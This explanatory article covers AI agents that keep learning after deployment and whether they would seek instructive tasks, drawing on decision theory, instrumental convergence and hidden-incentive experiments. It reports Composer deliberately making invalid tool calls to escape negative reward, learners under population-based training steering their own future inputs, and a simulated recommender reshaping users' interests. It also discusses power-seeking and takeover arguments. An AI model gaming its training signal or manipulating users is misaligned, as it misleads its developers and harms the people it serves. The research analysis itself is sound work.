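# AI agents that seek experience to expand their own capabilities

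## Agents that go on learning after release

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a system that works on a task over many steps, observing the result of each action before it chooses the next. Most agents in use in 2026 are built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network that has learned to predict text. An ordinary program feeds the model information and carries out the actions it selects, such as running a command or editing a file. Some agents go on learning after their developers release them. These agents can benefit both from a task's result and from learning something they can use later. An agent with some control over which tasks it does might come to choose them for what it can learn, even if nobody told it to. It is an open question whether agents would do this, and what in their design or training would cause it.

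Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. A policy is the rule that turns what an agent has observed into probabilities over its possible next actions. A reward is a number that scores how well the agent did, such as 1 if a piece of code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. An episode is one complete attempt, from the opening instruction to the final submission, after which the environment resets. Training runs the agent through many episodes and shifts the policy towards actions that led to high reward. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, write the policy of an LLM agent as $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and $c$ is its context, the text in front of it at that moment.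 If the architecture is fixed, past experience can therefore influence later behaviour only by changing the weights or the context.

Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights and then release it. Cursor, the maker of a code editor, described most other providers as training on static datasets or paid labelling and releasing a new named model every few months. One reason for freezing the weights is catastrophic forgetting, known since 1989, in which training a network on new material can overwrite what it learned before. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's account of the problem, mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more. Another reason is that records of ordinary use seldom show how well the model did. If a user closes the window without comment, it is unclear what the model should learn from the exchange.

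### What it means to keep learning

Subramani, Arike and colleagues, in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, call an agent a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. This is close to a yes-or-no test, but continual learners vary in how efficiently they pick up useful knowledge and how much they forget along the way. Persistence is also a matter of degree, since a lesson has to last only as long as it is useful. An agent that spent months in a single session with its whole history in view would qualify even if someone erased the session at the end.

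A formula in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether agents improve across linked professional assignments, covers all the variants:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

The agent's weights are $\theta_n$, and $s_n$ is everything it retains outside them, such as notes or saved procedures. The experience $e_n$ is the record of what the agent observed, what it did and what it was told about the result. The update procedure $U_n$ can be a round of reinforcement learning on the weights or just appending a line to a text file. If the weights stay frozen, $\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n$ and the agent learns only through changes to $s_n$.

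Mirtaheri and colleagues measured how much experience with earlier tasks helps an agent with later ones. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about nine billion weights, 109 tasks one at a time from four settings, including bug reports for a single software project and faulty queries on a single database. They scored 16 attempts at each new task before the agent could learn from it, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. With no memory, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time. Replaying its past attempts in its context raised this to 49.4% with the best of four replay schemes, and also training its weights with reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%. With replay alone, however, the agent often skipped inspecting and checking the task at hand.

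So experience was very valuable in these settings, where the tasks shared much hidden structure. But the agent could do nothing to get more experience, because the order of the tasks was set at random.

The evidence is less clear for more varied work. The best system in *Continual Learning Exam*, Claude Code running the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of levels with its weights frozen and one chance to revise after feedback. That score doesn't separate learning from general ability, because every system in the main comparison kept its stored state from task to task.

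### Five places where an update can persist

Subramani and colleagues list five update channels, or parts of an LLM agent that can undergo lasting changes during deployment: the weights, the context, memory banks, the surrounding program and the tools.

Composer, Cursor's coding model, is the clearest commercial case of an agent whose weights keep changing after release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. The company serves one version of the model to users, collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from their interactions with it, converts the users' reactions into rewards and computes new weights. It then evaluates the new version and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. In a side-by-side trial, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up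 messages fell by 3.13%.

Composer learns after release, but only collectively, and no single copy learns from its own recent work. The training signal is so noisy that it requires very large batches, and engineers run the whole cycle. Agents whose own weights change as they work are still mostly confined to research.

Claude Code, a coding agent, starts every session with an empty context. According to Anthropic's documentation page *How Claude remembers your project*, two kinds of text carry knowledge between sessions. Users write instructions in a file named CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. The agent also keeps its own notes on things like build commands and debugging insights, saving what it judges would be useful in a future conversation. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes load every session. This automatic note-taking is on by default, so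 lasting updates are in ordinary use in at least this product.

**Memory banks.** A memory bank can hold far more than fits in the context, and the agent retrieves only what seems relevant. Subramani and colleagues count CLAUDE.md as a memory bank, though the distinction between memory banks and context is loose because the model can use stored text only once it enters the context. Much of the design work concerns what to keep. *MemoryBank*, a system for dialogue agents covered in the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), strengthens important entries across conversations and lets redundant ones fade along a curve modelled on human forgetting. Simple memory banks are now common in products, but more active upkeep is newer. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions, extracts patterns and tidies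 its memories. Anthropic released it as a research preview in May 2026.

**Scaffold.** The scaffold is the program around the model that determines, for example, when the agent plans, splits a job into parts and checks the result. Human engineers revise scaffolds all the time, but agents that revise their own are mostly experimental. Subramani and colleagues give the example of SICA, a coding agent that edits its own source code in response to benchmark results. It went from 17% to 53% on tasks from SWE-Bench, a collection of real software issues. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, use "scaffold" more broadly, to include prompts, memory and tools, and observe that changes to the scaffold are typically faster, and easier to reverse, than changes to weights. They also see self-improving agents in general as moving from prototypes into deployed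 systems, so agents that revise their own scaffolds may not remain mostly experimental.

**Tools.** New tools lastingly extend what an agent can do, as when a developer connects a coding agent to the company's issue tracker. People still add most tools, but some research systems write and accumulate their own, and one badly made tool can leave the agent permanently worse. The procedures these systems store, called skill libraries, have their own research literature. An agent can also get better at using the tools it already has. *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* (Wang, 2026) includes learning to choose the right tool among its examples of an agent getting better at its job without a new model.

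### The question

None of these channels requires the agent to choose its experience. Composer's users decide what it works on, and Claude Code takes notes on whatever its user asks for. *Continual Learning Exam* ranks learning systems in five tiers by how much they decide for themselves. In the lowest tier, fixed rules determine what the agent learns from and when. In the second, the agent makes those decisions, but people still set the tasks. In the highest, the agent chooses its own research problems. The paper places current products such as Claude Cowork and Codex in the lowest tier, with signs of the second because they have some choice over what to keep.

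Besides keeping lessons, an agent can look for them, even if it has no control over how it learns. Subramani and colleagues compare this to people, who cannot edit the mechanisms by which their brains learn but do seek out experiences that will teach them something. Such an agent has three kinds of choice, illustrated by picking one bug from a queue of twenty, reading one set of documents rather than another, and rewriting a confusing stretch of code to avoid misreading it next time.

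An agent with such freedom might make these choices partly for their learning value, meaning how much a task improves its performance on later tasks. This is hard to detect because useful work is often instructive too. An agent that picks a hard bug may have picked it only because it was the most urgent. To tell the difference, a tester would have to offer the agent two equally urgent bugs that it was equally likely to fix, only one of which would teach it anything reusable.

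A preference for the instructive bug could come about in three ways.

The designer may reward learning directly, for example by giving the agent a bonus for getting better at predicting its surroundings. The agent then seeks experience because its designer built it to, and the remaining issue is how far it goes to get it.

An agent may instead value learning as a means to its other goals. For example, a coding agent that expects to spend a year on one project has reason to start with a bug that leads it through unfamiliar parts of the code, whatever its goal for the project. This requires more of the agent than valuing learning for its own sake, because it has to anticipate later tasks and expect to retain what it learns until then.

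The training process may also favour agents that happen to learn more. For example, a company might run fifty variants of an agent for a month, then copy the ten with the best results in the final week. Variants that happened to take on instructive work early would have improved more by then, so their habits would spread, even if no variant foresaw the benefit. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) provide some experimental support for this idea. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, they found that an outer process that compares and copies learners could bring out behaviour that ordinary training had left dormant.

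The three can look identical from outside, but they should behave differently when circumstances change. An agent that values learning only as a means has no reason to prefer the instructive bug once it knows that no further tasks are coming, but a preference that came from a direct reward or from selection could well persist as a habit.

### Incentives present, revealed and pursued

An agent that would benefit from learning will not necessarily try to learn. Krueger and colleagues define terms that help draw this distinction. An incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if, given sufficient capacity and training experience, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

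Suppose a courier earns a fixed sum per delivery and may decline orders. An order in an unfamiliar district takes her ten extra minutes, but knowing the streets will save her three minutes on each later delivery there. If she can expect at least four of those, she has an incentive to accept. But if she adjusts her habits only by looking at each evening's takings, that incentive is hidden from her. She earns less on the evening of the detour and the benefit is spread over other days, so she learns to decline such orders. Comparing whole months could reveal the incentive. Even then she might not pursue it, because she may never have accepted such an order or may dislike the traffic.

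The same three questions apply to a learning agent, and each needs different evidence. Whether an incentive is present depends on the tasks and the scoring. Whether it is revealed depends on the training method, above all on how far into the future results count towards reward. Whether the agent pursues it can be judged only from its behaviour. From here on, "present", "revealed" and "pursued" are used in these senses.

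All three held for Composer, though the incentive was to avoid a negative reward rather than to learn. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded any training example in which the model had made an invalid tool call, that is, a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer could therefore avoid a negative reward by making an invalid call on a task it was likely to fail. The training method revealed this incentive, and Composer began to make invalid calls on purpose. The team fixed this by counting such calls as failures. Until then, Composer's behaviour influenced which of its experiences were used in its training.

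An agent's behaviour can mislead observers about whether it has a revealed incentive to seek instructive tasks. An agent that never seeks them may have no such incentive, but it may also be unable to recognise them, have had too little training, or have had stronger reasons to do something else. Krueger and colleagues therefore tested their learners in extremely simple environments, where they could be confident that a revealed incentive would show up in behaviour. They also point out that a behaviour can occur incidentally when no incentive for it is revealed. For example, an agent that works through bugs in alphabetical order will sometimes pick the most instructive one.

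## Why learning is worth something to almost any goal

An agent can learn facts from a task, such as which of two servers is unreliable, and skills, such as how to write queries in an unfamiliar language. Both help with later tasks, largely regardless of what those tasks are for. The argument that information is valuable is older than the one for skills, and it has a proof.

### Free information

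In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent can't expect to lose by looking at free evidence before it decides. Such an agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the values it places on the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It also revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence. The logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931, as Torsell points out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024). Frank Ramsey had proved another version in the 1920s, in a note published much later as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

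Suppose a coding agent must choose between a software library it knows and a new one. The known library will give a result worth 5. The new one will give a result worth 10 if it is compatible with the rest of the program and 0 if it isn't, and the agent puts the chance of compatibility at 40%. The new library's expected value is therefore 4, so the agent should use the one it knows. Now suppose the agent can first run a free test that shows for certain whether the new library is compatible. The table shows how much each choice contributes to expected value under each test result.

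| | Compatible (40%) | Incompatible (60%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old library | 0.4 × 5 = 2 | 0.6 × 5 = 3 | 5 |
| New library | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.6 × 0 = 0 | 4 |
| Better choice in each column | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Without the test, the agent has to commit to one row, and the better row totals 5. The test lets it take the better entry in each column, for a total of 7, so the test is worth 2.

Good's proof makes the same comparison for any number of acts and results. Let $H_i$ be the hypotheses about the world, $E_k$ the possible results of the observation, and $u_{ij}$ the utility of act $j$ if $H_i$ is true. The contribution of act $j$ under result $k$ is

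$$f(j,k) = \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

and the theorem is the inequality

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\geq\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k).$$

The left side is the expected utility of looking and then choosing, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing without looking. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that has looked can still choose what it would have chosen otherwise. It is strictly larger unless the same act would be best whatever the result.

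The same rule holds for imperfect information. A compatibility test that is right 80% of the time raises the agent's expected value from 5 to 6. One that is right 55% of the time leaves it at 5, because even a favourable result would not make the new library the better choice. There is a 12% chance that the library is incompatible and the 80% test approves it anyway, which leaves the agent with 0 instead of 5. The theorem guarantees only that the agent does no worse on average, judged by its own beliefs before it sees the result.

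*Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves that, for agents that act over many steps, adding observations to the agent's record never lowers the expected value of an act. That value includes everything the agent could go on to achieve.

The proof holds for any utilities $u_{ij}$, whether they measure how fast a program runs or how many paperclips a factory makes. The value of the information depends on the goal, and for some goals that value is zero.

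### What the theorem takes for granted

The inequality doesn't account for what the agent gives up by looking. The coding agent should give up as much as 2 for a perfect test, but giving up 3 would leave it worse off.

Looking must also leave the world and the agent's options unchanged. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and is sure it is dry because he lit it earlier to check. A software agent would make the same mistake if it tested a single-use access code by using it.

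The agent must expect to keep control over its later acts and to use the information well. Skyrms gives the example of a compulsive loser, who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst act available. The agent must also expect to keep its goals, since a later self with other goals might use the knowledge to work against its present goals. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, relax this last condition a little. They prove that an agent unsure of its own values gains on average from pausing to clarify them, under fairly broad conditions. One of these conditions is that the agent doesn't expect the clarification to make any option look better or worse on average.

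LLM agents learn through further training or by writing notes that they read later, not by Bayes' rule. Skyrms shows that the theorem also holds under a much weaker assumption, that the agent trusts the coming change in its beliefs. This means that, on the supposition that it will later put the chance of rain at 70%, it must put the chance at 70% now. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) describes the result as a Bayesian agent trusting a more informed version of itself. An agent whose developer is about to retrain it on noisy user feedback may have little reason for such trust.

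The final condition is that nobody else reacts to the agent's learning in a way that hurts it. London and Mohseni credit the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that other people's responses to information-gathering can leave everyone worse off. In a game of chicken, a driver who can see that her opponent has locked his steering wheel has to swerve. If her opponent knew that she couldn't see, he would have no reason to lock it. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues proved in *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) that nearly every game can be changed slightly to give a player more information but a worse result.

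There are also goals that depend partly on not knowing something. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She would rather not read a free plot summary first, because it would spoil the novel.

Most of these exceptions don't arise in ordinary work such as fixing a program, but the condition that learning uses no resources almost always fails.

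### Learning to do more

In Good's theorem, learning improves the agent's choice from a fixed list of possible acts. A new skill adds acts to the list. If the agent can still do everything it could before, the best act on the longer list is at least as good as the best on the shorter one, whatever the goal.

This argument holds only under certain conditions. Training that adds new skills can erase old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that choosing among more options takes longer, so it can be reasonable to prefer fewer. An agent that practices a new task also usually performs worse at first, because it is normally worse at tasks it has never done.

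Suppose a routine task earns an agent a reward of 10. A novel task earns only 6, but it teaches the agent something that adds 1 to the reward from every later task. The agent can learn this lesson only once. If it chooses the novel task, it gives up 4 now and gains 1 on each later task, so the novel task is the better choice if more than four tasks follow.

Many agents give less weight to later results. In reinforcement learning, designers usually express this with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A result one task ahead counts $\gamma$ times as much as the same result now, a result two tasks ahead counts $\gamma^2$ times as much, and so on. If $N$ tasks follow, the novel task is the better choice when

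$$\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^N = \frac{\gamma\,(1-\gamma^N)}{1-\gamma} > 4.$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, the lesson is worth 3.69 over five later tasks and 4.22 over six, so six are needed for it to be worth more than 4. Over an endless run of tasks, the sum approaches $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is above 4 only if the factor is above 0.8. An agent with a factor of 0.75 would turn down the novel task even if it expected to work forever. With a factor of 0, only the current task counts, so the agent never has a reason to learn.

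The discount factor can represent risk instead of impatience. Either a 10% chance before each later task that the agent loses the lesson, or a 10% chance that the work stops, has the same effect on the sum as a factor of 0.9. The result also depends on how widely the lesson applies. If it helps with only half of the later tasks, an agent with a factor of 0.9 needs 21 later tasks to come out ahead, up from six.

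An agent gains more from learning early, because it can use the lesson on more tasks. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, similarly argues that thinking about technology sooner spreads the effort over more uses. An agent that values learning only as a means should therefore seek instructive tasks at the start of a long job and seek them less towards the end.

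**Copies.** A developer can run many copies of an AI agent at once, and the copies can share what they learn. Composer's copies already learn collectively, though through a process that engineers run. Suppose 100 copies share one memory, and one of them takes the novel task. The cost is still 4, but the lesson now returns 100 each time all the copies complete another task. With $M$ copies and an endless run of tasks, learning is worthwhile if

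$$\frac{M\gamma}{1-\gamma} > 4, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \gamma > \frac{4}{M+4}.$$

The threshold is 0.8 for a single agent, about 0.29 for ten copies, and about 0.04 for 100, so a group of 100 would gain from the lesson even if its agents were extremely short-sighted.

Only one copy has to do the learning. If all 100 took the novel task together, they would give up 400 in total to learn what one copy could have learned by giving up 4, and each would again need more than four later tasks to make up its loss. The gain is also multiplied only for an agent that cares about the whole group's results. A copy that cares only about its own would prefer to leave the novel task to another copy.

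### Exploring without a curiosity bonus

If the coding agent has no free test, it can find out whether the new library is compatible only by using it on a real task. Trying the new library has an expected value of 4, compared with 5 for the old one. But if the agent has another task of the same kind, it can use what it learned, which raises the expected value of that task from 5 to 7, as calculated earlier. Before discounting, trying the new library first has a total expected value of 4 + 7 = 11, compared with 10 for staying with the old one. With just one further task, the agent should experiment if its discount factor is above 0.5. With an endless run of tasks, a factor above one third is enough.

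This is a small Bayes-adaptive problem, a decision problem in which the agent doesn't know how its environment will respond to its acts, starts with probabilities for the possible answers and revises them as it goes. The standard way to solve such a problem is to treat the agent's beliefs as part of its situation. If $s$ is the state of the environment and $b$ the agent's beliefs about how it works, the value of being in that situation is

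$$V(s,b) = \max_a \, \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, V(s', b') \;\middle|\; s, b, a \right]$$

where $r$ is the reward for act $a$, and $s'$ and $b'$ are the state and the beliefs that follow it. An act can be best even though its immediate reward is poor, because it leads to better-informed beliefs $b'$ and so to better choices later. The equation contains no bonus for novelty or surprise. The only reward in it is the reward for the task, and an agent that maximises it will explore for as long as the information is worth its cost and then stop. In the library example it stops after one trial.

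The same equation can account for skill if the state $s$ includes what the agent is able to do, such as whether it has already learned the lesson from the novel task. An optimal agent would then practise when practising has a higher expected value than its other options.

Arbital contrasts this kind of calculation with human curiosity. An agent that wanted only paperclips would estimate how many more paperclips it would get by learning a fact. Natural selection gave people a separate drive to find things out, whether or not the knowledge is useful.

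Computing the best policy exactly is possible only for small problems, because the number of beliefs an agent might come to hold grows very quickly with the length of its history. Practical agents rely on approximations, which can lead them to explore too little. So even when the equation shows an incentive to explore, a trained agent may not respond to it.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, define an agent as having an incentive to observe something if seeing it before deciding would strictly increase the best expected utility the agent could achieve. In their example, a system recommends how many calories a person should eat, based on the step count from a fitness tracker. The system has an incentive to observe the person's physical activity, even though it can't measure it. It has no incentive to observe an estimate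 of walking distance derived from the step count, because the estimate adds no information to the count.

### The argument from instrumental convergence

If learning helps with almost any goal, we may be able to predict that an agent will try to learn even if we don't know its goals. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals.

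The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an influential version of the argument in 2008. An agent can act on itself as well as on the world, and if it makes itself better at reasoning, it will do better at everything it tries afterwards. He called self-improvement one of several "basic AI drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless something counteracts them. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, divides the incentive to become more capable into incentives for better hardware, better software and a better model of the world, and the last favours gathering information. Arbital's list of convergent strategies includes learning about the world and exploring possible designs for a period before using the best one.

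*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the usual statement of the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals would make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom counts cognitive enhancement, meaning improvements in rationality and intelligence, among these goals and expects agents to value many kinds of information for similar reasons.

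But Bostrom also argues that an agent has no general reason to want knowledge it will never use. For example, a gambler with inconsistent beliefs about probability can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but an agent that never bets can leave such inconsistencies alone. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own. Learning also takes time, effort and storage, and an agent may prefer to know less if learning takes too much of them. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. In a note on technology, he adds that an agent that heavily discounts the future may decline to invest in new capabilities, as in the 10-versus-6 example.

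Bostrom says the incentive to learn would be enormous for an agent that has nearly unlimited goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence and gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. For other agents, his argument supports the weaker conclusion that learning is often worth something, and that how much depends on the agent's goals and situation.

### Counting the goals that an option serves

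Later researchers tried to replace "a wide range of goals" with something they could calculate. Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

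Here $R$ is a reward function drawn at random from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and it represents a goal. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward that the best policy for that goal collects starting from state $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward the agent gets for being in $s$, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose an agent can take one of two training courses. The first prepares it for one permanent job, and the second lets it choose among three others. If the reward for each job is a random number between 0 and 1, the single job is worth 0.5 on average, and the best of the three is worth 0.75. These averages are called the power of the two positions. The second course is also the better choice for three quarters of the possible goals, because each of the four jobs is equally likely to be the best and the second course offers three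 of them. Empowerment, another measure of an agent's options, doesn't use rewards.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that theorems of this type assume the goal is a discounted sum of rewards over time and make strong assumptions about the environment. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, is more critical and raises five challenges to the leading theorems. The measure also describes what the best possible policy would do, which training seldom finds.

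Tarsney's own version needs fewer assumptions. He imagines an agent that maximises expected utility and has random goals, meaning that no outcome is favoured in advance, none is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent among all of them. He compares situations by the lotteries they make available, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some more, the random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends the other's range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

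Free information fits this scheme, as Tarsney points out in connection with Good's theorem. An agent that gets the information can still act as if it hadn't, so it keeps all its old lotteries and may gain new ones. The same is true of a free skill that doesn't displace another.

However, most real choices involve giving something up. In the 10-versus-6 example, an agent that takes the novel task loses the chance to earn 10 on the current one, so neither choice offers everything the other does. Tarsney's result then doesn't predict which task the agent will choose, and an observer would have to know how much the agent cares about later tasks. He also proves that no convergent goal, including power, can rank all of an agent's options. He expects such results to predict behaviour best where an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is close to Bostrom's special case.

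The result applies to the choice between two bugs that differ only in what they teach. If learning the lesson has no downside, an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals should think the agent is more likely to pick the instructive bug.

### From useful to sought

Bostrom argues that if something would help with most goals, agents are likely to pursue it. Gallow thinks this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, he writes, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what the agent would have to give up, the chance of failure and the alternatives. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to improve its own mind first.

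Thorstad draws the same distinction, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) develops it further, arguing that it is much harder to show what agents will do than what would help with a goal, because agents have several goals and aren't always willing to sacrifice the rest for one. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the inference also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. An example from Arbital shows why. Buying a $20,000 plane ticket would help someone get to San Francisco compared with staying at home, but not compared with buying a $400 ticket from another seller. Similarly, a novel task promotes an agent's goals compared with doing nothing, even when a routine task would promote them more.

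Tarsney offers a partial reply. If an option is better for almost any goal when it requires no sacrifice, agents will also give up something to get it. He shows that an agent would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for the chance to reach a situation that extends its options in every direction. The disagreement is then largely about how much an agent would give up to learn. An agent with many tasks ahead of it is likely to seek a useful lesson that requires little sacrifice.

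Gallow also objects more directly. He supposes that an agent's desires are random and asks which choices they would make rational. He proves that in any one-off decision between two acts, the agent is just as likely to prefer either. In sequences of decisions, he finds a bias towards acts that leave the agent with more choices later, but none towards cognitive enhancement. He also finds that random desires tend to favour acts that leave less to chance, and he thinks enhancement, if anything, leaves more to chance, since the agent can't foresee what it will choose once it is smarter.

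This objection is stronger against radical self-improvement than against ordinary learning. An agent that learns how to build a particular program can foresee quite well what it will do with the knowledge. Gallow's result about one-off decisions counts for little against learning as a means, because such decisions leave no later choice in which to use a lesson. The bias he finds towards having more choices later may well cover some new skills, although he doesn't say so. The random desires he considers cover everything that happens, including which act the agent chooses, so they are as likely to favour ignorance for its own sake as knowledge. But developers train agents to complete tasks, and an agent that mainly wants its tasks to go well has more use for learning than one with random desires.

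Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the objection that AI systems might want some power without wanting it strongly enough to seek human extinction. They say the exact strength of arguments from instrumental convergence is still under investigation. Most of this debate is about whether AI systems would take power from humanity. To show that they would, one must show that an agent would accept terrible consequences for the sake of power. An agent with several goals could easily choose the more instructive of two bugs, because that choice doesn't require accepting such consequences. For the same reason, a preference for instructive bugs would be only weak evidence that an agent would seek power.

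Both the objections and the replies concern agents that maximise expected utility. Tarsney assumes that agents do this, but he is sceptical of the argument that enough optimisation would turn any agent into a maximiser. Training on short tasks may never have rewarded a language model for planning beyond the current task. Such a model could behave like an agent with a discount factor of 0 even if it had a year of work ahead.

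## When training rewards investment in later ability

An incentive to learn can exist without affecting what an agent does. Training changes behaviour by crediting actions for the results that follow, and the credit horizon is how far into the future those results count.

If reinforcement learning credits an action only for reward within the same episode, an agent gets no credit for learning something that pays off in the next one. It therefore learns to avoid a novel task that gives a reward of 6 when a familiar task would give 10, no matter how many tasks are still to come.

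Later results can count in at least four ways. A designer can add up reward over several episodes, so that an early action gets credit for a later success. An outer process can compare many learners after they have run for a while and copy the best ones, along with the habits that helped them improve. Developers can do much the same by hand when they decide which version of a product to keep. Finally, an agent may infer from what it knows about its memory that a lesson will last.

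What carries over from one task to the next also matters. A coding agent that tidies a messy program will find the next bug easier to fix, but so will any other agent working on it. If the agent learns a new programming language, it can use that knowledge on other programs too. Learning the language is an investment in the agent's own ability, while tidying improves the environment. The founding experiment on hidden incentives was only about the environment.

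### A game against one's past self

Krueger and colleagues tested whether a learner designed to be short-sighted would stay that way. They adapted the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In their version, a single agent plays against its own previous move, so its reward depends on whether it cooperates or defects now and on which it did one step earlier.

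| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more at the current step, but cooperating adds 1 to the reward at the next step, so cooperating is worthwhile for any agent with a discount factor above 0.5. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2.

The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so only the current step's reward counted. The incentive to cooperate was still present, but they expected the learning algorithm to hide it. A learner passed the test if it mostly defected. They used a simple agent that couldn't observe its previous move and had a single adjustable number, which determined its probability of defecting.

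Plain reinforcement learning almost always passed. The team then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, an outer loop ranks the learners by their reward on the last step, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as how fast each one learns. With this addition, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though the reward had not changed and each learner's own algorithm still gave no weight to future reward.

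Failures were more common with large populations (the team tried 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and short intervals. A large population is more likely to include a few learners that happen to cooperate and do unusually well, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy them.

A similar test used prediction instead of a game. The learners had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best prediction was always zero. But if a learner predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became less variable at the next step and so easier to predict. Plain learners passed this test too, but under population-based training, learners often made a worse prediction now to make the next one easier.

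### Why the short-sighted learners cooperated

One explanation is that the outer loop has a longer credit horizon than the learners it copies. Each learner's training covers a single step, but the outer loop compares learners after several steps, when a defector's earlier choices are hurting its results.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the agents sometimes cooperated even when the interval was one step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also responds to a correlation between present and past cooperation. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so it is probably receiving the reward for that earlier choice. The outer loop copies it because it is doing well at that moment.

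They tested the two explanations separately. In one experiment, they used a different outer loop, which applied reinforcement learning to the total reward over each interval. The agents then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, as the first explanation predicts.

The other experiment used Q-learning without the outer loop. Q-learning estimates the average reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. The discount factor was still 0. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time.

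The payoff table helps explain this. If the agent were equally likely to have cooperated or defected on its previous move, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so it would defect. But an agent that has been cooperating usually gets 0 for cooperating again. If it switches to defecting, it gets 1/2 once and then −1/2 for as long as it continues. Its estimate for defecting falls, and it can end up cooperating again. In the runs that failed the test, the estimates for cooperating and defecting stayed close together at around −0.07.

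However, the agent always learned to defect unless the team gave it an invented memory of being penalised for defecting and started it in a state where it had just cooperated. Even then, this failure occurred in only 10 of 30 runs. The Q-learning result is evidence that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it gives little reason to expect such failures to be common.

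None of these agents became better at anything, because the game had no skill to learn and cooperating only improved the situation the agent would face next. Krueger and colleagues didn't test whether an outer loop could favour investment in ability in the same way, but it plausibly could, because copying a learner's weights copies both its skills and the habits that led to them.

### A simulated news service

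Their third environment was a simulated news service, in which a recommender chooses the top article for each user by predicting what they will click. The simulation assumes that seeing an article makes users more interested in its topic, and that users who like what they see come back more often. The recommender can therefore become more accurate either by improving its predictions or by making its audience easier to predict.

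The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

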